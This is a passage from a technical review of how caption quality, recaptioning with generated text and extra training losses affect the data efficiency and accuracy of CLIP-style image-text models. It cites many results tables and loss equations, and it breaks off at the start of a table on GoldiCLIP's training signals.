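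That left the mix of images as the main cause. The models were small by CLIP's standards, and the YFCC classifier still took its labels from captions, so the experiment did not remove language entirely. The team thinks language helps indirectly, because captions make it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled. Later work found that a model trained on LAION's 57 million photographs, which cover varied subjects, is as robust to other photographs as one trained on LAION as a whole. For robustness to drawings, the training images must also include drawings.

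### What captions leave out

A dataset can contain images of a concept and still fail to teach it to a model if the captions don't mention it. People who post a photograph of a match write "at the game today!" rather than "37 people standing behind a field". *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) calls this reporting bias. It attributes the bias to pragmatics, or how people use language in context, because speakers say what is informative and leave out what is obvious or irrelevant. Given a picture of a cat to the left of a dog, most people would write "a cat and a dog".

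The team searched LAION-2B's captions for words related to position, counting, negation and time. Some matches are false, such as "right of" in "right of way", so they checked 100 matches of each kind by hand to estimate how many captions actually describe one of these concepts in the image. They also tested CLIP models trained on LAION, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, on multiple-choice questions about pictures.

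| Skill | Captions that describe it | CLIP accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (on, under, left of, right of) | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% |
| Time (before or after an event) | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |
| Counting from 2 to 10 | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |

The models score near chance on position and time. They score below chance on negation because they tend to ignore the word "not". Each negation question offers four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red", and three of them deny something plainly visible in the image. A model that ignores "not" rates those three as better matches for the image.

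To see whether scale would help, Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models, openly released versions of CLIP, with the same dataset sizes and training lengths as in Cherti's grid. More compute did not reduce errors about position or time, and it only very slightly reduced errors about negation, which stayed around 87%. Counting improved, but the trend implies that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more compute. The pictures in the counting test originally came from LAION, which may have helped the models on that test. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered three of the four scores and raised negation only to 15.5%, still below chance.

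Rarity alone doesn't fully explain why CLIP models struggle to learn words for position. One caption in a thousand is still over two million of LAION-2B's pairs, and CLIP models learn many objects from a few thousand. Kamath and colleagues point out that a black horse and a pair of black shoes share a visible colour, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. Other researchers blame the contrastive loss, because a model can usually pick the right caption in a batch from the objects alone. Rarity may contribute to this problem, because when few captions mention position, few comparisons in a batch depend on it.

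People include the missing information more often when asked for it. The team had people caption the same 100 MS-COCO photographs under different instructions. With MS-COCO's original instructions, 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% referred to time. When the team asked for these, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. When asked for longer captions, people mostly added more of what they already tended to mention.

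The researchers did not have the resources to build a full training set this way. As a partial test, they further trained LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, on 26,000 examples. When 39% of the examples involved counting, its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same number of ordinary examples raised it to only 50.7%.

Captions written by a language model can have the same omissions, since such models learn from human text, and can also add errors. In LLaVA-1.5's training text, much of it written by GPT-4, 12.4% of the entries contain counting words, but only about 6% correctly count something in the image.

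## Rewritten and synthetic captions

*VeCLIP* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used models to rewrite the alt-text of images in a web dataset gathered at Apple. One image shows a house, and its original alt-text is "112 Lafayette Dr." The address may be correct, but a CLIP model can learn little from it except that street addresses go with houses. The replacement keeps the address and mentions the white roof, front porch and garden.

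A CLIP-score filter might well discard the original pair, even though nothing is wrong with the photograph. Recaptioning keeps the image and replaces or supplements its text with model-written text. Researchers choose a model to caption the images, decide how to combine the new text with the old, and then train CLIP as usual.

Captioning models also make mistakes. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph of a backyard with a swimming pool, whose alt-text was a street address and a photo number. BLIP2's caption gave a different address, in Palm Beach, which the model had apparently made up.

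### Choosing a captioner and mixing its text with the original

Nguyen and colleagues tested recaptioning on the DataComp benchmark, first comparing captioners with and without extra training on MS-COCO's human-written captions. The extra training raised BLIP2's score on a standard captioning test from 80.6 to 119.7. But when CLIP was trained on the resulting captions, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 28.1% to 22.7%, while its Flickr30K retrieval score rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. The captioner with the lowest score on the captioning test, an open version of CoCa, gave the best ImageNet accuracy (32.1%). It also wrote the most varied text, with 4.5 million different three-word sequences in a million captions, compared with 2.7 million for BLIP2. The team chose BLIP2 without the extra training because it did reasonably well on both tests.

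The mixture included the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, with their original web captions. The remaining images got BLIP2 captions, and each new pair was kept only if its CLIP score reached the same cutoff. In the pool of 128 million, this left 84 million pairs, including about 45 million whose images an ordinary CLIP-score filter would have removed. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for each pool size.

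| Captions used | 12.8 million | 128 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, whole pool | 2.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% |
| BLIP2, whole pool | 7.6% | 28.1% | 48.7% |
| Web, top 30% by CLIP score | 5.1% | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| BLIP2, top 50% by CLIP score | 8.0% | 30.2% | 52.6% |
| Mixture | 7.6% | 31.7% | 59.8% |
| Web, top 30%, images like ImageNet's | 3.9% | 29.7% | 63.1% |
| Mixture, images like ImageNet's | 4.5% | 28.1% | 64.3% |

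Adding BLIP2's captions to the filtered web captions raises accuracy by 2.5, 4.4 and 2.0 points at the three scales, and the average over DataComp's 38 tasks by 2.4, 4.0 and 2.2 points. BLIP2's captions alone beat the filtered web captions in the two smaller pools but fall more than five points behind in the largest.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model-written captions become repetitive in large numbers. A single BLIP2 caption usually has more words than a web caption, and more of those words name something visible. But as the sample grew, the number of distinct nouns and three-word sequences rose more slowly for BLIP2 captions than for web captions. They also suggest that the choice of images matters more in a large pool, which would explain why selecting images similar to ImageNet's helps so much there. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

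Retrieval improves much more than classification. In the 128-million pool, the average retrieval score on MS-COCO and Flickr30K was 19.7% with filtered web captions, 38.0% with the mixture and 41.7% with BLIP2's captions for every image. BLIP2 had been trained on MS-COCO, so at larger scales the team reported only Flickr30K, where the advantage remained. When the same 38 million images were used with BLIP2's captions instead of their web captions, retrieval scores rose by more than half but ImageNet accuracy fell from 27.3% to 26.1%.

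Recaptioning also takes a lot of compute. For the 1.28-billion pool, writing the captions took about 4,700 GPU-hours and computing CLIP scores another 725, compared with 960 for training the CLIP model. Several models can train on the same captions, which lowers the compute per model.

### Rewriting a caption without seeing the image

A language model can also rewrite the caption without using the picture. Fan, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites*, call this method LaCLIP. They gave the language model LLaMA three examples of a caption and its rewrite, followed by the caption to be rewritten. The examples came from four sources: two chatbots, human writers, and pairs of MS-COCO captions for the same photograph. LLaMA wrote one version in the style of each source. Each time an image comes up in training, the program picks at random from the original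 caption and its four rewrites.

The aim is to stop the text encoder from seeing the same sentence on every pass. ImageNet accuracy rose on all the datasets tested.

| Training set | Image encoder | Original captions | With rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | ViT-B/16 | 15.8% | 21.5% |
| CC12M | ViT-B/16 | 40.2% | 48.4% |
| RedCaps | ViT-B/16 | 42.9% | 46.2% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/16 | 67.0% | 69.3% |
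| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32 | 62.0% | 64.4% |

On CC12M, simpler ways of varying the text helped far less. Word-level changes such as swapping in synonyms gave 41.2%, and translating captions into another language and back gave 41.6%. The image encoder also improved, with linear-probe accuracy rising from 70.3% to 72.3%.

These gains depend on the original captions already describing the picture. LLaMA rewrote a caption about a man driving through the mountains and added a winding road and breathtaking views, which the picture may or may not show. When Lai and colleagues had a language model rewrite "112 Lafayette Dr.", it only changed "Dr." to "Drive".

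### Adding what the picture shows

VeCLIP combines the two approaches. The question-answering model LLaVA describes each picture in fewer than 20 words without seeing the alt-text. A language model, Vicuna, then merges the description with the alt-text into one short sentence. Training pairs each picture at random with either its alt-text or the merged caption. Lai and colleagues tested VeCLIP on lightly processed web data, with ViT-B/16 image encoders.

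| Unique pairs | Right MS-COCO caption first: alt-text | Right MS-COCO caption first: VeCLIP | ImageNet: alt-text | ImageNet: VeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 24.5% | 47.8% | 31.6% | 38.1% |
| 100 million | 47.2% | 64.8% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| 200 million | 52.2% | 67.2% | 63.7% | 64.6% |

The gain on ImageNet shrinks from 6.5 points to 0.9 as the dataset grows, but the retrieval gain is still 15 points with 200 million pairs. With 100 million pairs, VeCLIP beats Apple's CLIP model trained on 1.4 billion web pairs at finding the right caption (61.4%). Better text can therefore replace a great many extra pairs for retrieval.

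Keeping the alt-text was essential for classification. With 12 million pairs, training on the merged captions alone gave 21.0% accuracy on ImageNet, about ten points less than training on the alt-text alone. Lai and colleagues say this is because the merged captions are longer than the short prompts used for classification, and because the language model writes them all in much the same style.

*What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2024) measured the same trade-off on a far larger set. They built a version of LLaVA on the language model LLaMA-3 and used it to caption all 1.3 billion images they had from DataComp-1B. The average caption grew from about 10 words to 49. They then trained ViT-B/16 models for about 2.7 billion samples, mostly at low resolution, and varied how often an image appeared with its original caption.

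| Share of original captions | ImageNet | Right MS-COCO caption first | Right MS-COCO image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 60.9% | 40.5% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 61.9% | 42.7% |
| 80% | 69.2% | 61.5% | 42.2% |
| 100% | 69.7% | 57.3% | 37.7% |

Replacing any share of the original captions with new ones lowers ImageNet accuracy, and replacing all of them cuts it almost in half. Retrieval is best with a mixture and worst with new captions alone. Li and colleagues used 80% original captions, which lowers ImageNet accuracy by half a point and raises the score on each of the two retrieval tests by more than four points. A larger text encoder recovered the half point. Joining the original and new captions into one text worked poorly, with 43.3% accuracy on ImageNet.

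Restoring only a tenth of the original captions raises ImageNet accuracy by 22 points. The model may mainly need some practice with short texts, but the restored captions could also teach it many names, since a tenth of 2.7 billion samples is about 270 million web captions.

Much of what the new captions leave out is probably names. One image has the web caption "Western Kingbird", but its new caption describes a small gray and yellow bird with a black beak on a brown branch, without naming the species. The new caption makes the photograph easier to find by description, but a classifier built from class names needs the word "kingbird". Recaptioning can therefore lower concept frequency even though every image stays in the dataset.

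The gains are largest on long descriptions. With 80% original captions, the model ranked the right description of a city scene first in 85.0% of cases, up from 53.2%. GPT-4V, another model that describes images, wrote the test captions, so some of the gain may come from training on text in a similar style.

Image selection and recaptioning can work together. Lai and colleagues trained one ViT-B/16 on pairs chosen by a data filtering network and another on those pairs plus their own recaptioned pairs. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but the second ranked the right MS-COCO caption first 66.3% of the time, compared with 63.0% for the other.

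### Splitting a long caption into several targets

A detailed description may have ten sentences, each about a different part of the picture. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DreamLIP*, wrote such descriptions for the 30 million images of CC3M, CC12M and YFCC-15M, and trained on individual sentences. For each image $i$, the program draws $K$ texts at random from the web caption, a short model-written caption and the sentences of the long one. Every drawn text counts as a correct match. In the direction from text to image, the loss is

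$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,\,u_{ik})/\tau}}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\cos(v_n,\,u_{ik})/\tau}},$$

where $v_i$ is the image embedding and $u_{ik}$ the embedding of the $k$-th text. If one sentence mentions a lamp and another a grey sofa, the image embedding has to be close to both. A second loss works on parts of the image. It finds the patches most similar to a sentence, averages them, and trains the result to match that sentence better than the patches belonging to the image's other sentences do.

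In tests on CC3M, most of the benefit came from splitting the long captions into sentences. ImageNet accuracy was 20.3% with web captions, 24.4% with whole long captions, and 30.0% with sampled sentences. The short captions and the patch loss added another 1.1 points. Sampling more than about eight texts per image added little.

The table compares models with ViT-B/32 image encoders. The LAION-400M model trained on about 13 times as many images.

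| Training set | ImageNet | Car models | Right MS-COCO caption first | Right MS-COCO image first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million images, web captions | 49.0% | 16.2% | 35.0% | 23.5% |
| 30 million images, DreamLIP | 55.7% | 20.7% | 58.3% | 41.1% |
| LAION-400M, web captions | 62.0% | 77.0% | 53.7% | 34.8% |

DreamLIP beats the LAION model at retrieval but trails it by 6.3 points on ImageNet. With a ViT-B/16, the ImageNet gap is 8.6 points (58.4% against 67.0%). Shorter training may explain part of the gap, since 32 passes over 30 million images add up to just under a billion images seen. The gap is much wider on car models, which fits the idea that descriptions leave out names. With the ViT-B/16, DreamLIP also did worse than ordinary CLIP training on the same images at recognizing car models (22.7% against 25.4%) and flower species.

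Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *FLAIR*, used the same 30 million images and descriptions. For each image they sample eight texts of one to three sentences. An ordinary CLIP model has a single embedding per image, which has to be a compromise among all eight. FLAIR instead computes a separate image embedding for every text. If $V$ is the table of patch vectors and $u$ the text embedding, the image embedding is

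$$v(u) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(uW_q)(VW_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)VW_v,$$

where the $W$ matrices are learned and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax gives each patch a weight according to how well it fits the text, so a sentence about the background draws mainly on background patches.

If training compared an image embedding built with one text against a different text, the model could detect the mismatch from the texts alone. Xiao and colleagues therefore always compare the embedding with the text used to produce it, so for a mismatched pair the model has to detect that the image contains nothing the text describes. They use the sigmoid loss from SigLIP, which easily allows several correct texts per image, and add a second loss on an ordinary, text-independent image embedding to help classification.

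FLAIR beats CLIP models trained on billions of pairs at retrieving images by their details and at marking which pixels belong to an object. At classification, it only matches other methods trained on the same number of images. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *CLIP-FMoE* that DreamLIP and FLAIR still trail OpenAI's CLIP at classifying images into broad categories, and attribute this to the smaller amount of data. FLAIR is also slower to search with, because it has to recompute each image's embedding for every text query.

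Tran and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which could already match many names to images, on a version of CC3M recaptioned with descriptions. Its accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9% on ImageNet and from 77.9% to 69.1% on car models, but rose from 67.6% to 71.2% on types of scene, which descriptions usually do mention.

Training on descriptions can also make a text encoder too specialised for descriptions. According to *GoldiCLIP*, models trained this way often fail to generalise to other kinds of query, such as questions about a picture.

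### Why the first sentence dominates

CLIP's text encoder accepts only three or four sentences, which is one reason earlier methods seldom trained on long captions directly. *LoTLIP* (2024) points out that even DreamLIP doesn't use all the information in a long caption, because it samples only parts of it. Long-CLIP, a later variant of CLIP, raises the encoder's length limit and fine-tunes a trained CLIP model on about a million long captions.

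Allowing a model to take in longer captions does not ensure that it uses the later text. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues tested this in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) with DOCCI, a set of photographs with long descriptions. Swapping the first and fourth sentences of each description lowered Long-CLIP's accuracy at finding the right image by 9.7 points, and removing the first sentence lowered it by 17.1 points.

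They found two causes, one of which is the position of words in the text. Putting copies of the sentence "This is a photo." in front of a description adds no information, yet it lowered accuracy for OpenAI's CLIP, an open CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Accuracy fell most for the SigLIP models, even with only one or two copies. All four models had trained mostly on single sentences, so they had little training on words in later positions.

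The other cause is that people and language models usually begin a description with a sentence that sums up the whole picture, then go through the details. In a contrastive batch, that summary is generally enough to pick the right image, so the loss is already low and the model learns little from the rest. Longer captions alone therefore won't make a model learn the details.

The remedy changes only the training text. Lavoie and colleagues remove the summary sentence, pick some of the remaining sentences in random order, and add blank padding in front so that words also appear at later positions. The resulting model, DeBias-CLIP, improves retrieval with both long and short texts and depends much less on sentence order. However, it starts from a trained CLIP model, so its 1.2 million long captions are in addition to the hundreds of millions of pairs used to train that model.

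### Generated images and the data behind the generators

In SynthCLIP, a language model writes the captions and an image generator makes pictures to match, so neither comes from the web. Zheng and colleagues say it is meant to avoid mismatched captions, harmful content and a shortage of rare concepts. However, the earlier test with SynthCI-30M showed that using generated pairs does not automatically remove the effect of rarity.

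The number of generated pairs needed to replace a given number of real ones must depend on the generator and the test. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues that changed only the captioner and kept the same 128 million images, ImageNet accuracy ranged from 20.7% to 32.1%, and the captioners that were better for classification were often worse for retrieval. Generated images add more variation, because the generator also has to draw each concept correctly.

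Nearly all these methods depend on paired data that isn't counted in their dataset sizes. BLIP2 was trained on 129 million pairs, including some from LAION-400M, and the open version of CoCa was trained on LAION-2B. VeCLIP and the recaptioned DataComp-1B both rely on LLaVA, which uses OpenAI's CLIP image encoder, so they indirectly depend on OpenAI's 400 million pairs. Li and colleagues trained the rest of their captioner on only about 1.2 million further examples. DreamLIP's main captioner, ShareGPT4V, was trained on descriptions written by GPT-4V. Image generators can also depend on paired data. Stable Diffusion, for instance, uses CLIP's text encoder. LaCLIP is the main exception because it rewrites captions with LLaMA and no vision model, but this also means the rewrites add no new information about the image.

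## Extra training signals that get more from each pair

A contrastive loss only trains the model to match images with their captions, so much of the information in each pair can go unused. For example, if a caption describes two brown dogs asleep on a red sofa and no other caption in the batch mentions a dog, the model can match the pair without using the sofa, the colours or the number of animals. Researchers have added training tasks that use more of the image and text. Most of these tasks make each training step slower, so a method that needs fewer pairs may not need less compute.

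### Comparing two views of an image

Mu, Kirillov and colleagues (2021), in *SLIP*, added a task that uses no text. For each image, the program makes the usual crop for CLIP's loss and two more heavily altered copies, with random crops, flips, colour changes and blur. The same image encoder processes all three, and a small extra network turns the two altered copies into vectors. A batch of $N$ images gives $2N$ altered copies, and the model has to match each copy $a$ with its partner $a'$:

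$$L_{\text{view}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{a}\log\frac{e^{z_a^\top z_{a'}/\tau}}{\sum_{b\neq a} e^{z_a^\top z_b/\tau}},$$

where $z_a$ is the vector for copy $a$, scaled to length one. This is the loss of SimCLR, an earlier method for learning from images alone. SLIP simply adds it to CLIP's loss. ImageNet accuracy with a ViT-B/16 rose by four to six points on three small datasets.

| Training set | CLIP | SLIP |
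|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 17.1% | 23.0% |
| CC12M | 36.5% | 40.7% |
| YFCC-15M | 37.6% | 42.8% |

On YFCC-15M, SLIP beat plain CLIP by 5.6 points with a smaller encoder and 5.8 with a larger one. (The paper prints the second gain as 4.8, but the two scores are 40.4% and 46.2%.) Altering the images without adding the new loss gave at most 0.8 points. The extra task also made repeated passes over the data more useful. On CC3M, plain CLIP reached its best accuracy after 15 of 40 passes and then got worse, while SLIP kept improving until pass 35.

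In another experiment, Mu and colleagues computed the image-only loss on a separate set of 15 million photographs, ignoring their captions. Accuracy was 42.7%, almost the same as before. Extra images without captions therefore work about as well as the paired ones, so SLIP's gain doesn't depend on getting more from each pair. This helps anyone who has many images but few captions. However, SLIP needs more compute than CLIP, taking 30.5 hours to train on 64 GPUs compared with 22.3.

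### Finding more correct answers

DeCLIP, from Li, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Supervision Exists Everywhere*, adds several tasks at once:

$$L = 0.4\,L_{\text{CLIP}} + 0.2\,(L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}}) + 0.2\,L_{\text{views}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{neighbour}}.$$

The term $L_{\text{image}}$ trains the image encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of an image. For $L_{\text{text}}$, the program picks 15% of the caption's tokens, hides most of them, and trains the text encoder to predict the originals. For $L_{\text{views}}$, it makes a second version of each image and each caption, altering the caption by replacing words with synonyms, swapping words or deleting them. It then applies CLIP's loss to the three new image-caption combinations. A tighter crop can fit a caption better than the whole picture does, for example when the caption mentions only a cat in one corner.

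The last term gives each image a second correct caption. The program keeps about 64,000 recent caption embeddings and finds the one closest to the image's own caption. If $u'_i$ is that neighbour, the loss in the direction from image to text is

$$L_{\text{neighbour}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{v_i^\top u'_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{v_i^\top u'_j/\tau}}.$$

The model can thus also learn to match a photograph whose caption mentions being on the way to see vintage tractors with another pair's caption about a gathering of vintage tractors. CLIP's ordinary loss would treat the second caption as a wrong match for that photograph if both pairs were in the same batch.

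In tests on CC3M with a ResNet-50, CLIP scored 20.6% on ImageNet. Adding the extra views raised this to 24.8%, then adding the image and text tasks raised it to 25.4%, and adding the neighbours raised it to 27.2%. The extra compute explains little of the improvement. A DeCLIP step takes 1.5 times as long as a CLIP step, but doubling CLIP's training from 32 to 64 passes raised its score by only 1.1 points.

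Li and colleagues then trained on 88 million pairs, about a third of them from public datasets and the rest from their own web search.

| Image encoder | CLIP, 88 million pairs | DeCLIP, 88 million pairs | OpenAI's CLIP, 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 57.4% | 66.2% | 63.2% |

On the same pairs, the added tasks improve results by 5.6 and 8.8 points. DeCLIP also beats OpenAI's models with less than a quarter of the pairs. Its 32 passes total 2.8 billion samples, so it needs only about a third of the compute, even though each training step is slower. But the two teams collected different pairs, and the advantage nearly disappears when a linear probe replaces the class names. Averaged over 11 datasets, DeCLIP's image features beat OpenAI's by 0.8 points with the ResNet-50 and 0.5 with the ViT-B/32.

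### A test with 1.4 billion pairs

These early results come from datasets that are small by current standards. Weers, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Autoencoding Does Not Help Natural Language Supervision at Scale*, checked whether a similar gain would survive on a much larger one. Their extra task hides 75% of the input and trains a decoder to reconstruct the missing pixels and words:

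$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{pixels}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{words}}.$$

They also varied the pooling, which is how the image encoder combines its patch vectors into one embedding. The table gives ImageNet accuracy with a ViT-B/16.

| Unique pairs | Pooling | CLIP | CLIP with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 million | Learned weights | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| 11.3 million | Maximum | 33.1% | 35.2% |
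| 1.4 billion | Average | 61.8% | 57.4% |
| 1.4 billion | Maximum | 63.7% | 60.9% |

With 11.3 million pairs, reconstruction adds 4.1 points to the ordinary model but only 2.1 to one with better pooling, so a weak baseline accounts for half of the gain. With 1.4 billion pairs, reconstruction lowers accuracy by about three to four points. It still helps on CLEVR, a test with questions about arrangements of simple shapes, where it raises accuracy from 89.5% to 93.9% in the models with maximum pooling.

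Weers and colleagues suspect that the network wastes capacity on predicting irrelevant patches. If so, a larger network might do better, but they did not test one. They also did not test the losses of SLIP or DeCLIP. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that a five-point gain on 15 million pairs will carry over to a billion.

Hiding patches can also save compute. The method in *Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking* (2022) leaves out some of each image's patches and never reconstructs them, so the encoder has fewer to process. The same compute therefore covers more pairs, although the model learns no more from each one.

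### Writing captions as well as matching them

OpenAI dropped caption prediction because it learned too slowly on its own. CoCa and MaMMUT bring it back as an addition to matching. If $w_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th word of caption $i$, and $x_i$ is the image, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log P(w_{i,t}\mid w_{i,1},\dots,w_{i,t-1},x_i).$$

For the picture of the sofa, the model now has to predict "two", "brown" and "red" even when "dogs" is enough to match the picture to its caption. CoCa has an encoder and a decoder for text, while MaMMUT uses one text network for both jobs. That network processes the whole caption to produce an embedding, then goes through the caption again, predicting each word from the earlier ones and the image.

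The best-controlled evidence on these extra signals comes from MaMMUT. Nezhurina and colleagues trained MaMMUT and CLIP on the same pairs, over the same wide range of model sizes and training lengths, and tuned the settings for each. They set $\lambda=1$. CLIP does better at small compute budgets and MaMMUT at large ones, with the crossover between $10^{10}$ and $10^{11}$ GFLOPs. The crossover stayed in that range for ImageNet and MS-COCO retrieval, for three training datasets, and for two learning-rate schedules.

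Plain CLIP is often the better choice for a small project, at least for zero-shot tests. On the fitted ImageNet curves for DataComp's pairs, CLIP leads MaMMUT by about 58% to 55% at $10^{10}$ GFLOPs, the two are level at roughly 70.5% at $10^{11}$, and MaMMUT leads by 81.6% to 79.6% at $2.1\times10^{12}$. A CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 uses $10^{11}$ GFLOPs in about 600 million samples. A ViT-B/32 uses about a twelfth as much compute per pair, so it takes some 7 billion. For marking which pixels belong to which object, after further training on that task, MaMMUT takes the lead much earlier, at around $10^9$ GFLOPs.

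MaMMUT also needs only about half as many samples as CLIP to reach nearly the same accuracy. With a budget of $2.1\times10^{12}$ GFLOPs, the estimated best number of samples seen is 12.3 billion for MaMMUT and 23 billion for CLIP, with predicted accuracies of 79.8% and 79.4%. MaMMUT still uses as much compute because its network is larger (522 million parameters compared with 279 million). Both estimates assume that most of the samples are new pairs.

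Nezhurina and colleagues trained a MaMMUT model with a ViT-L/14 for 12.8 billion samples on DataComp's 1.4 billion pairs. It scored 80.3% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for the CLIP model that Gadre and colleagues had trained on the same dataset for the same number of samples. Its recall at 5 when finding MS-COCO images from captions was 71.2%, compared with 69.9% for the CLIP model. MaMMUT used 21% more compute, which, based on CLIP's curve, would account for about 0.4 points of the 1.1-point gain on ImageNet.

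The advantage may shrink further when pairs are scarce and have to be repeated. MaMMUT fell further below its predicted accuracy than CLIP did, so if repetition caused both shortfalls, it lowers the captioning model's accuracy more.

CoCa did worse than MaMMUT at equal compute. It may overtake CLIP at larger scales, but there are too few measurements to tell.

The case for captioning is stronger when the image encoder will feed a language model. *Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) dropped the contrastive loss and trained a single Transformer, GenLIP, to predict captions from image patches. When connected to a language model, GenLIP matched or beat encoders such as SigLIP 2 after seeing 8 billion samples, compared with SigLIP 2's 40 billion. GenLIP has no text embeddings to compare with its image features, so it cannot replace CLIP for searching or for classifying from class names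 in the usual way. The captions in its billion training pairs also came from the LLaMA-3 version of LLaVA, so that figure excludes the data used to train the captioner.

### SigLIP 2's combined recipe

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) combined most of these ideas in one long training run at Google DeepMind. The models were trained on 40 billion samples drawn from a set of 10 billion images with 12 billion alt-texts. English web pages supplied 90% of the training pairs.

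For the first 80% of training, the loss is the sum of SigLIP's yes-or-no matching loss and a decoder loss. The decoder learns to caption the image, give the coordinates of a region that matches a description, and describe the region at given coordinates. An object detector supplies the regions. The developers later discard the decoder, so running the finished model takes no extra compute.

The last 20% of training adds self-distillation, in which the model learns from a running average of its own weights. If $\theta$ are the current weights and $\bar\theta$ the average, each step updates

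$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta,$$

with $m$ slightly below 1. The averaged model, called the teacher, processes the full image. The current model sees eight partial views of the image and has to match the teacher's features for the whole. In a related task, it sees the image with half of the patches hidden and predicts the teacher's features for those patches. The complete loss is

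$$L = L_{\text{sig}} + L_{\text{decoder}} + w\,(L_{\text{partial}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{hidden}}),$$

where $w$ is between 0.25 and 1, depending on the size of the model. Tschannen and colleagues add these tasks late to limit the extra computation and memory. They compute them on separate altered copies, so the alterations cannot spoil the match between the original image and its caption. This teacher brings in no outside data, because it is only an average of the model itself.

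With a ViT-L/16, SigLIP 2 beats SigLIP by two points on ImageNet. The share of MS-COCO captions for which the right image ranks first rises from 51.2% to 54.7%. Accuracy in locating the object that a phrase describes, which is almost exactly what the decoder is trained to do, rises much more, from 67.3% to 86.0%.

Extra signals can therefore accompany better results even with 10 billion images. But SigLIP 2 also has a different mixture of languages, a new tokenizer and filters against social bias, so the added losses may not account for all of the two-point gain on ImageNet. SigLIP 2 gets better results than SigLIP from the same number of pairs and samples, but uses more computation per step.

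### Learning from a larger model

In ordinary distillation, the teacher is a separate model that has already finished training, usually a larger one. A CLIP teacher can supply its whole table of similarities for a batch. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that the teacher gives to caption $j$ for image $i$, and $p_{ij}$ the student's. In the direction from image to text, the student minimises

$$L_{\text{distil}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} q_{ij}\log p_{ij}.$$

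CLIP's usual loss is the special case where $q_{ij}$ is 1 for the image's own caption and 0 for all others. If a batch contains two photographs captioned "sunset at the beach", a good teacher gives both captions a probability near one half, so the student learns that both fit. TinyCLIP, MobileCLIP and MobileCLIP2 are families of small models trained with such teachers. Because the teacher assigns a probability to every caption, each batch carries more information, and a student should need fewer samples to reach a given accuracy.

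A teacher can also help by choosing the data. After their main training, the two smallest SigLIP 2 models train on another 4 billion samples with the ordinary matching loss. At each step, the program scores candidate pairs with both the teacher and the student, much as JEST does, and keeps the most useful ones. For the ViT-B/16, it keeps 32,000 of 64,000 candidates, so the 4 billion samples come from 8 billion candidates. Tschannen and colleagues credit this stage for their small models' especially large gains. The ViT-B/16 scored 79.1% on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% for its SigLIP counterpart.

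Distillation can reduce the number of samples a student needs, but that saving doesn't count the samples used to train the teacher. SigLIP 2's teacher had gone through the same 40-billion-sample training, followed by another billion samples from a carefully selected dataset. Distilling a good teacher into a small model can save a great deal if the teacher already exists, but anyone without one has to train it first, so their total need for pairs does not fall.

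### GoldiCLIP's six losses

GoldiCLIP, a 2026 model from Samsung, applies a similar combination to a small dataset. It draws on CC3M, CC12M and YFCC-15M, which nominally total 30 million images, but dead links reduced that to 27 million. Training makes 35 passes over them, or about 950 million images counting repeats. Each image has its web caption and the six model-written captions from DreamLIP.

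*GoldiCLIP* builds on FLAIR, which computes a separate image embedding for each text. It adds four decoder tasks and self-distillation to FLAIR's matching loss. The decoder writes captions, handles the two region tasks used in SigLIP 2, and answers questions about the image. The decoder's text passes through the text encoder first, so the text encoder also learns to handle questions. Self-distillation applies to both the ordinary image embedding and the text-dependent one. A small crop may show nothing that a given caption mentions, so *GoldiCLIP* averages the text-dependent embeddings over many captions before comparing them with the teacher's.

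Six losses of different sizes are hard to balance by hand. GoldiCLIP gives each loss $L_k$ a learned number $s_k$ and minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left(\frac{L_k}{s_k}+s_k\right).$$

For a fixed $L_k$, the best value is $s_k=\sqrt{L_k}$. A loss of 4 then gets a weight of 0.5 and a loss of 0.25 gets a weight of 2, so no task dominates just because its loss is large. But the weights reflect the size of each loss, not how much the task helps, and the developers still found it useful to double the captioning loss by hand.

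They tested the parts on CC3M with model-written captions, adding one at a time.

| Training signals | Right MS-COCO image first | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
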